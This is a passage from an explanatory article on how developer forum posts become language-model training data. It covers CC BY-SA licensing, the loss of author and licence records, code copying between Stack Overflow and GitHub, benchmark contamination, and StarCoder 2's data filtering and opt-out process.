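# Developer forum posts in AI training data: provenance, licences and test contamination

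## How developer forum posts become training data

Developer forum posts are the questions, answers, bug reports and comments that programmers write for one another on public websites. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn partly from these posts. An answer that somebody wrote in 2012 to help a stranger parse a date can end up in a model's training data years later, with or without the author's name and the terms of reuse. A text's provenance is the record of where it came from, who wrote it, when and under what licence. How much of a post's provenance survives depends on how the post reached the training data and what its collectors chose to keep.

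### The sites

Stack Overflow is a programming question-and-answer site that opened in 2008. Readers vote answers up or down, and the asker can mark one as accepted. The site belongs to the Stack Exchange network, whose other sites use the same format for mathematics, system administration and many subjects outside computing. In May 2024, the network's 169 English-language sites held 32.2 million questions and 47.7 million answers, according to *Large-Scale Analysis of Discussions by CS Educators Across the Stack Exchange Network* (2026).

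GitHub hosts software projects in repositories. Besides code, a repository has issues, where people report bugs or ask for features, and pull requests, where people propose changes to the code and others review them. Many of these contain no conversation. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, downloaded 590.7 million issues and pull requests and kept only the 108.1 million that had drawn some later activity, such as a comment or a review.

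Reddit has forums for particular programming languages and for beginners, where readers rank comments by vote. Competition sites such as Codeforces run timed programming contests, and afterwards contestants publicly discuss the problems and post write-ups of their solutions.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and benchmarks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, its developers adjust the model's numerical parameters so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. The body of text and code they use is the training corpus, and the date after which they added nothing to it is the training cutoff. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan*, give the standard form of the objective. The probability that the model assigns to a passage of n tokens is a product of predictions:

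P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training raises this product for the passages in the corpus. The formula has no term for a passage's author or licence. If a name is among the tokens, the model can learn to predict it like any other word, but training cannot restore a name that was removed beforehand. A trained model sometimes reproduces whole passages from its corpus, which is called memorisation.

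Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as instructions paired with good responses. Developers compare the resulting models using a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. HumanEval, for example, has 164 short Python tasks, and a program counts as correct if it passes the task's tests.

Forums make up a small part of a typical training corpus by volume. YuLan, a model from Renmin University of China, had a corpus of 1.68 trillion tokens. Question-and-answer forums supplied 26 billion of them, or 1.5%, compared with 72.6% for web pages. The forum figure is probably too low, since general web collections can also contain forum pages.

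### Why model developers want the posts

A good Stack Overflow page has a question in ordinary words, several ranked answers and working code. This is close to what users of a coding assistant type and hope to get back, and the votes provide a free, rough measure of quality. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) cites the match between the question-and-answer format and common uses of language models as a reason for including Stack Exchange.

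There is some direct evidence that training on the posts helps models write code. Orlanski, Yang and Healy (2022), in *Evaluating How Fine-tuning on Bimodal Data Effects Code Generation*, fine-tuned two small models on 2.2 million Python questions with their answers. One of them, CodeParrot, improved from solving 3.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt to 5.5%, and from 2.5% to 5.8% on MBPP, another set of basic Python problems. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the code in the answers, the HumanEval score was 3.5%, slightly below where the model had started. Without the explanations, it stayed at about 5.5%. On MBPP, most of the gain remained without the code, so the explanations and questions also helped.

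These models had about 110 and 125 million parameters, tiny by present standards, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current systems. Peña and Herbold worked with models of up to 7.2 billion parameters and masked the code to see what the surrounding discussion contributes. Further pretraining on issues and posts brought small and mostly inconclusive improvements on tasks about software text. One likely reason is that the models' original training data already included much of the same material.

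### The licence on a Stack Exchange post

Everyone who posts publicly on Stack Exchange does so under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse, including commercial reuse, on two main conditions: credit for the author and share-alike. The version depends on the date of the contribution, as Stack Exchange's *What is the license for the content I post?* sets out:

- before 8 April 2011: CC BY-SA 2.5
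- from 8 April 2011 up to, but not including, 2 May 2018: CC BY-SA 3.0
- since 2 May 2018: CC BY-SA 4.0

The site shows the licence of each revision separately. A thread with a question from 2010, an answer from 2015 and another from 2020 therefore falls under all three licence versions, and so does a training document made from it.

Stack Overflow's *Attribution Required* (2009) requires anyone who republishes a post to indicate visibly that the text comes from the site, link to the original question, show the name of every author, and link each name to that author's profile. Stack Overflow's announcement of its first bulk download (2009) says that under the share-alike condition, anyone who alters or builds on the work may distribute the result "only under the same or similar license to this one." So a blogger who copies an answer word for word must give the credit and include a notice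 of the licence, and one who translates it must also release the translation under CC BY-SA or a compatible licence. Creative Commons' summary of version 3.0 states that the licence does not affect uses the law permits anyway, such as fair use in the United States. Whether training a model triggers any of these conditions is in dispute.

On GitHub, issues, pull request descriptions and their comments inherit the repository's licence, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text. Reddit posts carry no open licence by default.

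### The routes from post to corpus

Seven routes matter. The table gives what normally survives in the material that a corpus builder receives, before any processing of their own.

| Route | Author | Date | Score | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data dump | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Site's interface for programs (API) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Common Crawl | as loose text, if at all | as loose text, if at all | as loose text, if at all | seldom in usable form |
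| Mirror sites | often lost | often lost | often lost | often lost |
| Snippets in repositories | only if the copier noted it | date of the copy | no | the repository's instead |
| GitHub event archives | yes | yes | reactions | needs a separate lookup |
| Paid feeds | not public | not public | not public | not public |

A **data dump** is a bulk download of a site's public posts. Stack Exchange has produced one since 2009. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) announced that the dump would be hosted there, and it remained free to the public there for a decade. Since July 2024 the company has offered the files only to people who promise not to train a language model on them, as heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reported, though volunteers continue to upload copies. The files include provenance details for each post.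 *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) lists the creation date, score, and user numbers of the owner and last editor among the fields. The database company ClickHouse's version of the posts table also has a licence column.

On this route, information is lost later, when a developer converts table rows into training text. Orlanski and colleagues removed the HTML markup and joined the title, question and answers into one sequence, with the accepted answer first and the rest ordered by score. The resulting text reflected the scores only in the order of the answers and omitted the author and date. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes the same ordering, with the comments included. Many developers never handle the dump themselves. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), for example, describes a corpus that includes a ready-made Stack Exchange set covering 364 sub-communities.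 Anyone who reuses such a set gets only what its compilers kept.

The **API** lets a program request particular posts and receive them in their current state. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to collect about three million unanswered questions for a benchmark, and filtered them by age, views and votes. Each benchmark item consists of a title, body, keywords, comments and site name. Stack Exchange's *API Terms of Use* require every application to show that its content comes from the network, but that rule suits a website with readers better than a corpus.

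**Common Crawl** is a public archive of web pages that many training corpora draw on. Forum pages can enter a corpus this way without anyone choosing them, as long as the site allows the archive's crawler. The archive is an obvious source of discussions from Reddit or a competition site, which have no official dump like Stack Exchange's. Zhu and colleagues used the plain-text version of the archive's files to save disk space. In plain text, a user name or vote count may still appear near an answer, but no label distinguishes it from the surrounding words. Tools that strip menus and footers remove more, including the licence notice in Stack Exchange's footer.

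Recovering a licence from web text is hard. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes searching the archive for Creative Commons notices and then checking the 1,000 largest domains by hand. Only 537 passed; on the others, the checks could not confirm that the licence covered all the text. The search also missed many valid notices because websites often display the licence as an image.

**Mirror sites** republish other sites' posts, usually for advertising revenue. *Attribution Required* was a 2009 complaint about them. A crawler that downloads a mirrored post collects only the attribution that the mirror left in place. If a developer later removes duplicate pages from the corpus, the mirror's copy may be the one that remains, because comparing the texts cannot show which came first.

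**Snippets in repositories** enter training data as source code. A programmer pastes ten lines from an answer into a project and publishes the project on GitHub, and the file then ends up in a corpus of source code. Unless the programmer added a comment with a link, the file doesn't show who wrote those lines, and the project's licence appears to cover them even though the project's owner did not write them. If the answer's author never granted that licence, this is licence laundering, which can be unintentional. The term means redistributing a work under terms its owner did not set, usually by someone who does not own it.

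Issue threads usually come from archives of GitHub events. GH Archive has stored GitHub's public activity in hourly files since February 2011. In *OpenGitHub*, a repackaged version, each comment's record includes its text, the author's user name, the time and the number of reactions. It doesn't include the repository's licence, so the Common Pile team had to look that up elsewhere. *OpenGitHub* is released under ODC-By, an open database licence that covers the compilation but gives nobody new rights in the comments.

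The event record has also become less complete. GitHub (2025) announced that from that October event records would no longer include a commenter's association with the project, although its main API still supplies this. *Everything You Always Wanted To Know*, ClickHouse's analysis of the archive, shows a larger gap. Since mid-2025 the feed has contained almost nothing but code uploads, so a corpus that relies on it will lack many recent issues and comments.

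**Paid feeds** are the newest way forum posts become training data. Google and OpenAI have contracts for Reddit's data, according to BigDATAwire (2025), and ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reported that Stack Overflow had made deals with the same two companies. The contracts are private, so outsiders cannot check whether names, dates or licences come with the text.

Keeping authors' names with their texts matters for removal as well as credit. Some corpus builders offer an opt-out, which lets authors have their work removed, but it only works for texts the builder can still connect with a person.

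### Two meanings of "data leakage"

Researchers use "data leakage" for two different problems, and forum posts can cause both.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers, exact or reworded, in the text a model learns from. A high score may then reflect recall instead of skill. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) list common ways this happens, including through copies of the benchmark's own files, and through blog posts or solution write-ups that discuss its problems. Overlap is almost guaranteed when the benchmark itself comes from forums. Peña and Herbold compared their corpus with a benchmark of 1.1 million items, most of whose tasks drew on the same kinds of source, and had to discard 516,200 documents. This removal, called decontamination, works by matching text, so it can miss material that has been thoroughly reworded.

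Testers who cannot inspect a corpus can check for contamination indirectly, either by using problems published after the training cutoff or by applying a perturbation, a change meant to keep models from relying on recall without making the problem harder. Reddy M and Karmakar had 100 general-knowledge questions reworded, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. But GPT-4o did almost nine points better on the new wording, which suggests that much of the change is noise because there were so few questions, or that some rewordings changed the difficulty.

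A model trained on forum posts can reveal private data, such as an e-mail address or a password that someone pasted into a bug report. Before its first data dump in 2009, Stack Overflow had a similar concern about exposing private data and cited AOL, whose 2006 release of supposedly anonymous search records had allowed reporters to identify users. Stack Overflow limited the dump to what visitors could already see on the site, which protects account details but not secrets that people typed into their posts. GitHub archives carry a further risk because the upload records in *OpenGitHub* have a field for each code author's e-mail address, and the event table behind *The Common Pile v0.1* has comments only as people first posted them. A password that its owner edited out a minute later would still be there.

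## Code copied between Stack Overflow and GitHub

Programmers were copying code between Stack Overflow and GitHub long before anyone trained a language model on either site, and most of the copies did not credit the source. A training corpus built from GitHub repositories therefore includes some files whose apparent author and licence are wrong.

### From answers into projects

Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, ran three searches of public GitHub projects for Java code from Stack Overflow answers. Two used methods too laborious or slow for more than a small number of snippets, so the third looked only for exact copies, which are easier to find.

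One search checked 13.3 million files for copies of the ten Java answers that GitHub files linked to most often, using a pattern for each answer that tolerated small changes such as renamed variables. The most popular answer was a short method that turns a number of bytes into readable text such as "1.0 kB". Its pattern matched 448 different files, only 97 of which had a link to Stack Overflow.

In another search, Baltes and Diehl used a copy-paste detector, which compares sequences of code tokens, to look for 222 snippets in 2,313 popular projects. They set it to ignore matches shorter than 40 tokens. This excluded nearly all false matches, but in a trial the detector found only 35% of the copies they already knew about from links.

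In the search that covered the most snippets, Baltes and Diehl looked for the exact text of 29,370 Stack Overflow snippets in 1.7 million GitHub files, ignoring spacing, comments and brackets. They then discarded trivial snippets, snippets also available elsewhere, and the ten matches in which the GitHub copy was older than the answer.

| Search | Copies found | Copies with a link to Stack Overflow | Projects with a copy |
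|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns for ten answers | 4,198 | 9.6% | 3,291 of about 336,000 (1.0%) |
| Copy-paste detector | 297 | 23.6% | 199 of 2,313 (8.6%) |
| Exact text | 1,369 | 7.6% | 764 of 64,281 (1.2%) |

(For the exact-text search, the paper's summary table has 1,332 projects instead of 764, without an explanation.)

Baltes and Diehl concluded that at most a quarter of copied snippets are credited. Nearly 9% of the popular projects contained at least one of the 222 snippets they searched for. The project counts are best read as minimums, because Stack Overflow has millions of answers.

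In a sample of 97 files with links to Stack Overflow, none met all four of the site's attribution requirements. Most gave only the web address, and eight also named the answer's author. Share-alike was a bigger obstacle. None of the projects with copies used CC BY-SA, which Creative Commons advises against using for software. The only other licence that complied was version 3 of the GPL, a share-alike software licence that Creative Commons accepts for adaptations of CC BY-SA 4.0 material. Only 85 projects, or 1.8% of those with copies, used that licence and gave credit. In December 2015, Stack Overflow tried to remove the problem by proposing the much looser MIT licence for code in new posts, but it shelved the plan a month later after a heated discussion with its users.

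Baltes and Diehl surveyed the owners of projects in which they had found matches, and 87 replied, about 12% of those contacted. Three quarters of the respondents did not know that Stack Overflow content was under CC BY-SA, and two thirds did not know that they had to give credit. The survey also served as a check on the matches. Of 74 owners who answered a question about one particular match, 43 confirmed that the code came from Stack Overflow, 20 denied it and 11 did not know. Baltes and Diehl inspected the 20 denials and judged that eight were probably coincidences involving short snippets and 12 were real copies.

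The researchers also wrote to the people who had posted the ten popular answers. Four replied, and none of them much minded the missing credit. Four people are too few to represent everyone who posts answers, but their replies suggest that losing the record of where code came from often bothers the people who need that record more than the people who wrote the code.

These figures cover only close copies of popular Java answers. Credit may be more or less common in other languages. Baltes, Kiefer and Diehl (2017), in a short forerunner of the study, found more links to Stack Overflow in R, Python, C# and Objective-C files than in the other languages they examined. However, they counted only links, so the difference could come from more copying or from crediting sources more often. Some of the snippets may also be too simple for copyright to protect, in which case the licence doesn't matter,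 though the record of origin is still missing.

### From projects into answers

People also copy code from open-source projects into Stack Overflow answers. The code then appears to readers to be under CC BY-SA, whatever licence its author chose.

Romansky, Hindle and colleagues (2018), in *Sourcerer's Apprentice and the study of code snippet migration*, built a tool to find such cases. It splits Python code into blocks, such as single functions, and reports a match when two blocks share at least 80% of their tokens. It takes the licence from the source file or, if none is found there, from the package's licence file. They compared 1,000 randomly chosen Python packages with Stack Overflow and found 80,796 matches. The package had an MIT licence in 46,709 of them and version 3 or later of the GPL in 4,136. Romansky and colleagues counted all of these as licence conflicts, because none of the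 packages used CC BY-SA.

That total greatly overstates the copying. The researchers read samples of the matches and judged 15 of 63 medium-length ones to be copies, and only 4 of 63 long ones. Calling the MIT cases "conflicts" also overstates the problem, since the MIT licence lets people reuse code under other terms as long as they keep the copyright notice. Only posters who left out the notice broke the licence, and Romansky and colleagues did not check whether the text around the code in these posts gave credit.

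Their comparison with the official Python 2.7 documentation is more convincing. It produced 68,491 matches, and 47 of a sample of 63 were exact or slightly altered copies. The documentation's licence requires credit to the Python Software Foundation. Among 697,401 posts about Python, the researchers found six that mentioned the foundation and none that credited it properly. The true rate of credit is probably somewhat higher, because a search for the foundation's name would miss a post that just said "from the docs" and included a link.

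The study did not establish who copied from whom. The tool can record when someone last changed a block, but Romansky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace the origin of the matches and that all of them were ambiguous. One match, a function for indenting XML, appeared both in a GPL package and in an answer that cited no source. The package's author could have written it, taken it from Stack Overflow or found it elsewhere. The documentation is much more likely to have been copied into posts than the other way round, because people answering questions about Python routinely quote its manual.

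Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018) give firmer evidence of which way code was copied in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*. They compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with 111 open-source projects, choosing project releases more than two years older than their copy of Stack Overflow. Two detection programs found 2,289 possible matches, and two researchers examined every one. They classed 153 snippets as copied from a particular project, counting only those with evidence of copying, usually a remark by the poster. A hundred of these were out of date by the time of the study, and ten contained bugs that the project had since fixed.

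The licence usually disappeared because projects put it at the top of a file and posters copy a method from the middle. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues found 214 snippets whose licence notice was missing or different on Stack Overflow. They call these potential violations because an author may relicense their own work. In one case, a developer of the charting library JFreeChart had posted code from that project under a looser licence, perhaps on purpose. The 214 snippets had 7,112 copies in 2,427 other GitHub projects, and only 995 of those copies had the same licence as the original. But only 12 of the copies mentioned Stack Overflow, so most could have come directly from the original projects.

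Ignorance of the licence does not fully explain the missing notices. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues also surveyed experienced answerers. Of the 200 who post code, 124 knew about CC BY-SA, but 197 never included a licence with their snippets and 138 never checked for a licence conflict. Some thought their snippets were too small to matter. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on software licences, describes similar two-way copying between Stack Overflow and Android apps.

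### Copies in a training corpus

Copying between projects also makes licences harder to track. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) traced copied files across nearly all public open-source software and found a potential licence problem in 39.4% of the combinations of projects it examined. Companies often check licences by looking at a project's dependencies, the outside libraries it formally declares, but only 2.43% of the copying was visible that way.

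In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how such copying affects The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code for training language models. Its compilers selected files that had either a permissive licence (one with few conditions, such as MIT) or no licence. The full collection has 583 million distinct files, and a more heavily cleaned edition has 87 million.

Git, the system that records changes to most open-source projects, computes a fingerprint from a file's contents, so identical files have the same fingerprint in every repository. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up each fingerprint in World of Code, a research archive of almost all public repositories and their histories. They treated the project with the earliest recorded copy as the origin, and compared that project and its licence with those listed in The Stack v2.

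| | Full collection | Smaller edition |
|---|---|---|
| Files that also appear in other projects | 90.3 million | 9.8 million |
| Of these, files with a different origin from the one listed | 60.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Of these, files whose origin has a different type of licence | 22.5 million | 1.7 million |

The Stack v2 listed the wrong origin for about two thirds of the copied files, or roughly 10% of the full collection. A wrong origin often doesn't change the licence, and some errors are harmless, such as the 9.3 million files listed with no licence whose earliest project had a permissive one. The worrying cases are the files listed as permissive whose earliest project had either no licence (10.3 million files), in which case the author reserves all rights by default, or a restrictive licence such as the GPL (2.9 million). Together they make up 2.3% of the collection.

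Some of these 13 million will be false alarms, because the same person may own both projects or a file may have its own licence that differs from the project's. Other cases will be missed, because the earliest public copy is not necessarily the original. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites a study in which Katzy and colleagues found licence inconsistencies in every training dataset they examined, even though the datasets' compilers had selected the code by its repository's licence.

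Copies also miss later fixes. From a sample of one file in 128, Jahanshahi and Mockus estimated that 17.3% of the files in the full collection had a newer version somewhere. About a sixth of those, or around 3% of the collection, had an update whose description contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". Of the 20 such descriptions they read, three were not clearly about bug fixes. In the smaller edition, they counted 19,944 files with a publicly catalogued security flaw that a later version fixed. Half of the updates in the study dated from June 2020 or earlier, and the collection was released in 2024. They did not test whether training on the unfixed files makes a model write worse code.

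*Cracks in The Stack* searches for copies by comparing file fingerprints. Changing one character of a file changes its fingerprint, so the search finds only exact copies of whole files. It would miss a function that someone pasted from a Stack Overflow answer into their own file. None of the paper's figures therefore measure the copying that Baltes and Diehl found. If there are few false alarms, the share of files containing code under the wrong licence must be higher than 2.3%.

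### A function that changes licence

Records of where code came from and how it is licensed can go wrong without anyone intending it, as this invented example shows. In 2013, Ana writes a 30-line function for parsing dates and publishes it in a project under version 3 of the GPL. Two years later, Ben pastes the function into a Stack Overflow answer without the notice at the top of Ana's file. In 2019, Carla copies it from Ben's answer into a new file in her own MIT-licensed repository and adds no link. A company then builds a training corpus from repositories with permissive licences, and its filter accepts Carla's file because her repository has an MIT licence.

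| Record | Author | Licence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's project | Ana | GPL 3.0 | 2013 |
| Ben's answer | Ben | CC BY-SA 3.0 | 2015 |
| Carla's repository | Carla | MIT | 2019 |
| Entry in the corpus | none, only the name of Carla's repository | MIT | 2019 |
| Text the model trains on | none | none | none |

Assuming the function is original enough for copyright, only the first row is right. Ben could not put Ana's code under CC BY-SA without her permission, and Carla could not have put it under MIT even if Ben had written it. Both are cases of licence laundering, a risk that some corpus builders try to reduce by vetting their sources individually. The company's filter worked as designed, because the repository does have an MIT licence.

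Even if Carla had followed Stack Overflow's attribution rules exactly, she would have credited Ben rather than Ana. If Ana later asked the company to leave out her work, an opt-out based on her repositories would miss Carla's file.

The methods in these studies would also have trouble finding Ana. A search by file fingerprint would identify Carla's repository as the origin, because no identical file existed before hers. A search for Stack Overflow snippets would lead to Ben. Finding Ana would require comparing individual functions across both sites and checking the dates. Even then, if she had first published a function somewhere else, it would appear to originate with whoever brought it to GitHub.

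## StarCoder 2: how one model's forum data was prepared

BigCode, a joint research project of Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released the StarCoder 2 code-writing models in 2024, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They are far weaker than current models, but Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the models' training corpus in enough detail to trace a forum post from the public site to the final training text.

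Outsiders know much less about the leading commercial models. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google did not disclose how they had developed GPT-4 and Gemini. Anyone could download Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder, but their developers had not disclosed the training data. In 2026, the leading companies still publish no comparable account of which forum posts they use and what they remove.

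Some smaller developers do publish their mix of datasets. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of each dataset in every stage of training an Italian company's model. AIAL (2025) hosts a summary, on a European Commission template, of the data used to train SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model. Both developers left most of the cleaning to the datasets' compilers, so anyone who wants to know what happened to a particular post has to read papers like BigCode's.

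BigCode's disclosure was incomplete at first. A user named Chinglin asked in *Where is the-stack-v2-train-extras* where to find the training data that did not come from repositories, and another user wanted the issues and pull requests. BigCode later posted the processed Stack Overflow files in *starcoder2data-extras*.

Forum text made up a small part of the corpus. For the largest model, Stack Overflow supplied 10.3 billion of 913 billion distinct tokens (1.1%), GitHub issues 11.1 billion (1.2%) and pull requests 19.5 billion (2.1%). Most of the rest was repository code from The Stack v2. Training covered the whole corpus about four and a half times. The team evidently valued the forum text, since they kept all of it for the smallest model but left out Wikipedia and scientific papers.

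### Stack Overflow posts

The first StarCoder used only data from GitHub, as Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, explain. For StarCoder 2, the team added Stack Overflow's data dump of 14 September 2023. They report removing every question with fewer than three answers. When they inspected the remaining threads, they found many answers that did not belong to the question above them, and blamed format errors in the dump. They then built a filter to remove the mismatches:

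1. They selected 20,000 question-answer pairs and had Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, rate them.
2. They took the 10,000 pairs with the highest ratings as examples of a good match.
3. They paired the answers from the other 10,000 with random questions, as examples of a mismatch.
4. They trained a classifier on both sets of examples.
5. They plotted its scores for some of the data and chose a threshold of 0.1 by hand.
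6. They averaged the scores of all the answers to each question, and removed the question and its answers if the average was below 0.1.

The classifier builds on an existing model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Training brings the vectors of a matching question and answer closer together. The paper does not define the score, but it is probably the cosine similarity of the question's vector q and the answer's vector a:

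s(q, a) = (q · a) / (‖q‖ ‖a‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A result of 0 usually means the texts are unrelated, so a threshold of 0.1 is lenient.

Because the filter averages the scores of a thread's answers, it keeps or removes the whole thread. If three answers score 0.5, −0.1 and −0.2, the average is 0.07 and the filter removes all three, including the good one. If the first answer scores 0.8 instead, the average is 0.17 and both mismatched answers stay.

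The filter also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. The bad pairs in its training data matched questions with answers to unrelated questions, so it was trained to detect whether an answer is on topic. An incorrect answer about the relevant function would probably pass. The paper doesn't report how many threads the filter removed or how accurate it was.

### Do the numbers add up?

Lozhkov and colleagues ended up with 11.4 million questions and over 10 billion tokens. If every question had at least three answers, the corpus must contain at least 34.2 million answers and 45.6 million posts in total. But a Stack Overflow page newer than the dump advertises only a little over 58 million questions and answers. That would leave about 12 million posts for all the questions with fewer than three answers, their answers, and everything the classifier rejected.

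This is arithmetically possible but very hard to believe. The totals in *Large-Scale Analysis of Discussions by CS Educators Across the Stack Exchange Network* give about 1.5 answers per question. At that rate, Stack Overflow would have about 23 million questions and 35 million answers. The 11.4 million selected questions would then have nearly all the site's answers, and the other 12 million almost none.

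The final count is almost certainly inconsistent with the paper's description of the filter. The filter may have been looser than described, or the 11.4 million may be a count of something else, such as question-answer pairs. Counting the answers in the files that BigCode published should show which explanation is right.

### GitHub issues

The issues came from GH Archive. Lozhkov and colleagues reused the procedure from the first StarCoder:

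- They cut out the text that e-mail programs add when someone replies to an issue by e-mail, deleted issues with a message of less than 200 characters, and shortened very long comments to 100 lines by cutting out the middle. This removed 17% of the text.
- They removed comments by bots, which they recognised from keywords in the user name. This eliminated 3% of the issues.
- They kept conversations between two or more people. If only one person had written in an issue, they kept it only if it had less than 7,000 characters of text and no more than ten events, such as comments. These rules removed 38% of the remaining issues.
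- They replaced the participants' user names with numbers.

The filter uses the number of participants as a rough measure of quality, because GitHub issues have no equivalent of Stack Overflow's score for each answer. As a result, it discards some very useful threads, such as those in which a developer reports a difficult bug, investigates it alone over a dozen comments and posts the solution.

The team filtered pull requests more strictly than issues, removing those from repositories with non-permissive licences and those that the project had not approved or merged. The description of the issue filters does not mention a licence check.

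### One answer, before and after

Suppose that in 2016 a user called priya_k asks on Stack Overflow how to parse a date with a time zone. Three people answer. One of them, old_tom, posts ten lines of Python with an explanation, and priya_k accepts his answer. If the thread passes the filters, the procedure changes his answer as follows:

| In the data dump | In the training text |
|---|---|
| Tom's code and explanation | kept |
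| Score of 31, accepted | kept |
| The name old_tom | a number, such as "username_2" |
| "As priya_k wrote" | her user name removed |
| "See maria82's answer to another question" | kept, because maria82 did not take part in this thread |
| Tom's e-mail address at the end | a placeholder, if the detector finds it |
| Title of the question | missing |
| Comments below the answer | missing |
| Position on the page | random |
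| Date | missing |
| Licence (CC BY-SA 3.0) | missing |
| Link to the thread | missing |

Placeholder usernames are numbered separately in each thread, so the same person can be "username_2" in one thread and "username_0" in another. This protects people's privacy to some extent, though anyone can still paste a sentence from a post into a search engine. It also prevents anyone from using the processed text to collect all of one person's posts, either to credit them or to remove their work.

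The formatted text retains none of the four things that Stack Overflow's attribution rules require. Stack Overflow threads also start with the same special marker as GitHub issues, so the text does not clearly show which site it came from.

Some of the losses also make the data less useful. Lozhkov and colleagues note that their copy of the data lacked question titles, which often state the problem most clearly. Without dates, an answer from 2010 that recommends an abandoned library looks as current as one from 2022. Scores don't solve this, because older answers have had more time to collect votes.

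BigCode also treated licences differently depending on the source. The team excluded repository code under share-alike licences such as the GPL because they were unsure how the open-source community felt about training on it, and because there was relatively little of it. Stack Overflow posts are under CC BY-SA, which is also a share-alike licence, so the same doubt seems to apply to them. The paper's description of the Stack Overflow data doesn't mention the licence.

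### Which steps applied to which source

Lozhkov and colleagues summarise the preparation in a table. These are the rows for repositories and forums, with two others for comparison:

| Source | Near-duplicates removed | Malware scan | Decontamination | Opt-out | Personal data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository code | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Issues | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, and participants' user names |
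| Pull requests | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, and participants' user names |
| Stack Overflow | no | no | yes | no | yes, and participants' user names |
| Documentation | yes | no | no | no | names, keys and e-mail addresses |
| Small maths and coding sets | no | no | no | no | no |

To decontaminate the data, the team deleted any document that contained text from any of five benchmarks, including HumanEval, MBPP and the prompts of DS-1000, a test made from Stack Overflow questions. They ignored spaces and line breaks when comparing texts, so a copy with different indentation would still match. Some test material still remained in the training data. Few documents matched exactly. For the first StarCoder, this step removed 558 of nearly 13 million Python files, and no other language had more matches.

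The small datasets in the last row include more than 13,000 programming-contest problems with solutions, and the team did not check them for overlap with the benchmarks.

The opt-out column matters most for people who write on forums. People could ask BigCode to leave out code they had published on GitHub, but not the same code published in a Stack Overflow answer.

### Opting out in practice

BigCode's tool for checking and removing code is called "Am I in The Stack". A developer enters a GitHub user name, and the tool lists any of that user's repositories in the dataset. It also links to a removal request on GitHub, which takes two clicks if the developer is already logged in. Because the request comes from a GitHub account, BigCode can automatically check that the requester owns the repository (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023, *The BigCode Project Governance Card*).

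*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the first results. Nine people, with 299 repositories between them, asked for removal before the cut-off of 31 October 2022. BigCode had already excluded 161 of these repositories because they lacked a permissive licence. The other 138 were in the first release, and BigCode removed them from the second. Nine is a small number, but BigCode had announced the dataset only on 27 October and did not introduce "Am I in The Stack" until 15 November.

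The number of opt-outs stayed low even after developers had more time. By the time BigCode prepared the data for the first StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. For StarCoder 2, the team announced the upcoming training run on X and accepted opt-out requests until 20 November 2023. It removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, which took out 22,066 of more than 650 million source code files.

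It is hard to tell how much of this was consent and how much was ignorance. Hughes and colleagues discussed the dataset with 50 people in interviews and workshops. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed work, and none of the interviewees wanted to opt out. But the team had recruited participants through open-data and internet-activism events and a research institute, so they were better informed than most developers and probably more favourable to sharing data. Some people who did opt out wanted BigCode to ask permission first, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying. Others feared legal liability if a model's output was traced to them, thought their code was too poor to learn from, or had left personal data in it.

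Only a repository's owner can opt out, which excludes many of the people who wrote its contents. BigCode extended the procedure to issues in March 2023, but someone who writes a long bug report in another person's repository still depends on that person to request its removal. People who contribute code depend on the owner in the same way. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion on the forum of the software project NixOS, a contributor objected to the inclusion of all the project's repositories but did not have the authority to opt out for the organisation. Another user asked why anyone who felt this way would contribute to a project under the MIT licence.

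A request also doesn't cover copies in other people's repositories, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. Removing near-duplicates can make this worse. The StarCoder 2 team kept one file from each group of similar files, preferring the repository with the most stars and forks, so they could have kept a popular project's copy instead of the author's own.

Removal can also come too late. BigCode planned to update The Stack about every three months, but the release notes in Hugging Face's *The Stack* show a gap of almost three and a half years between opt-out cutoffs. Version 1.2 excluded repositories whose owners had opted out by 9 February 2023, and version 1.3 excluded those whose owners had opted out before 29 July 2026. Users had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023. The terms of use require them to switch to the newest version, but switching does not change models that have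 already been trained. Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from a trained model an open technical problem.

### Finding names, e-mail addresses and keys

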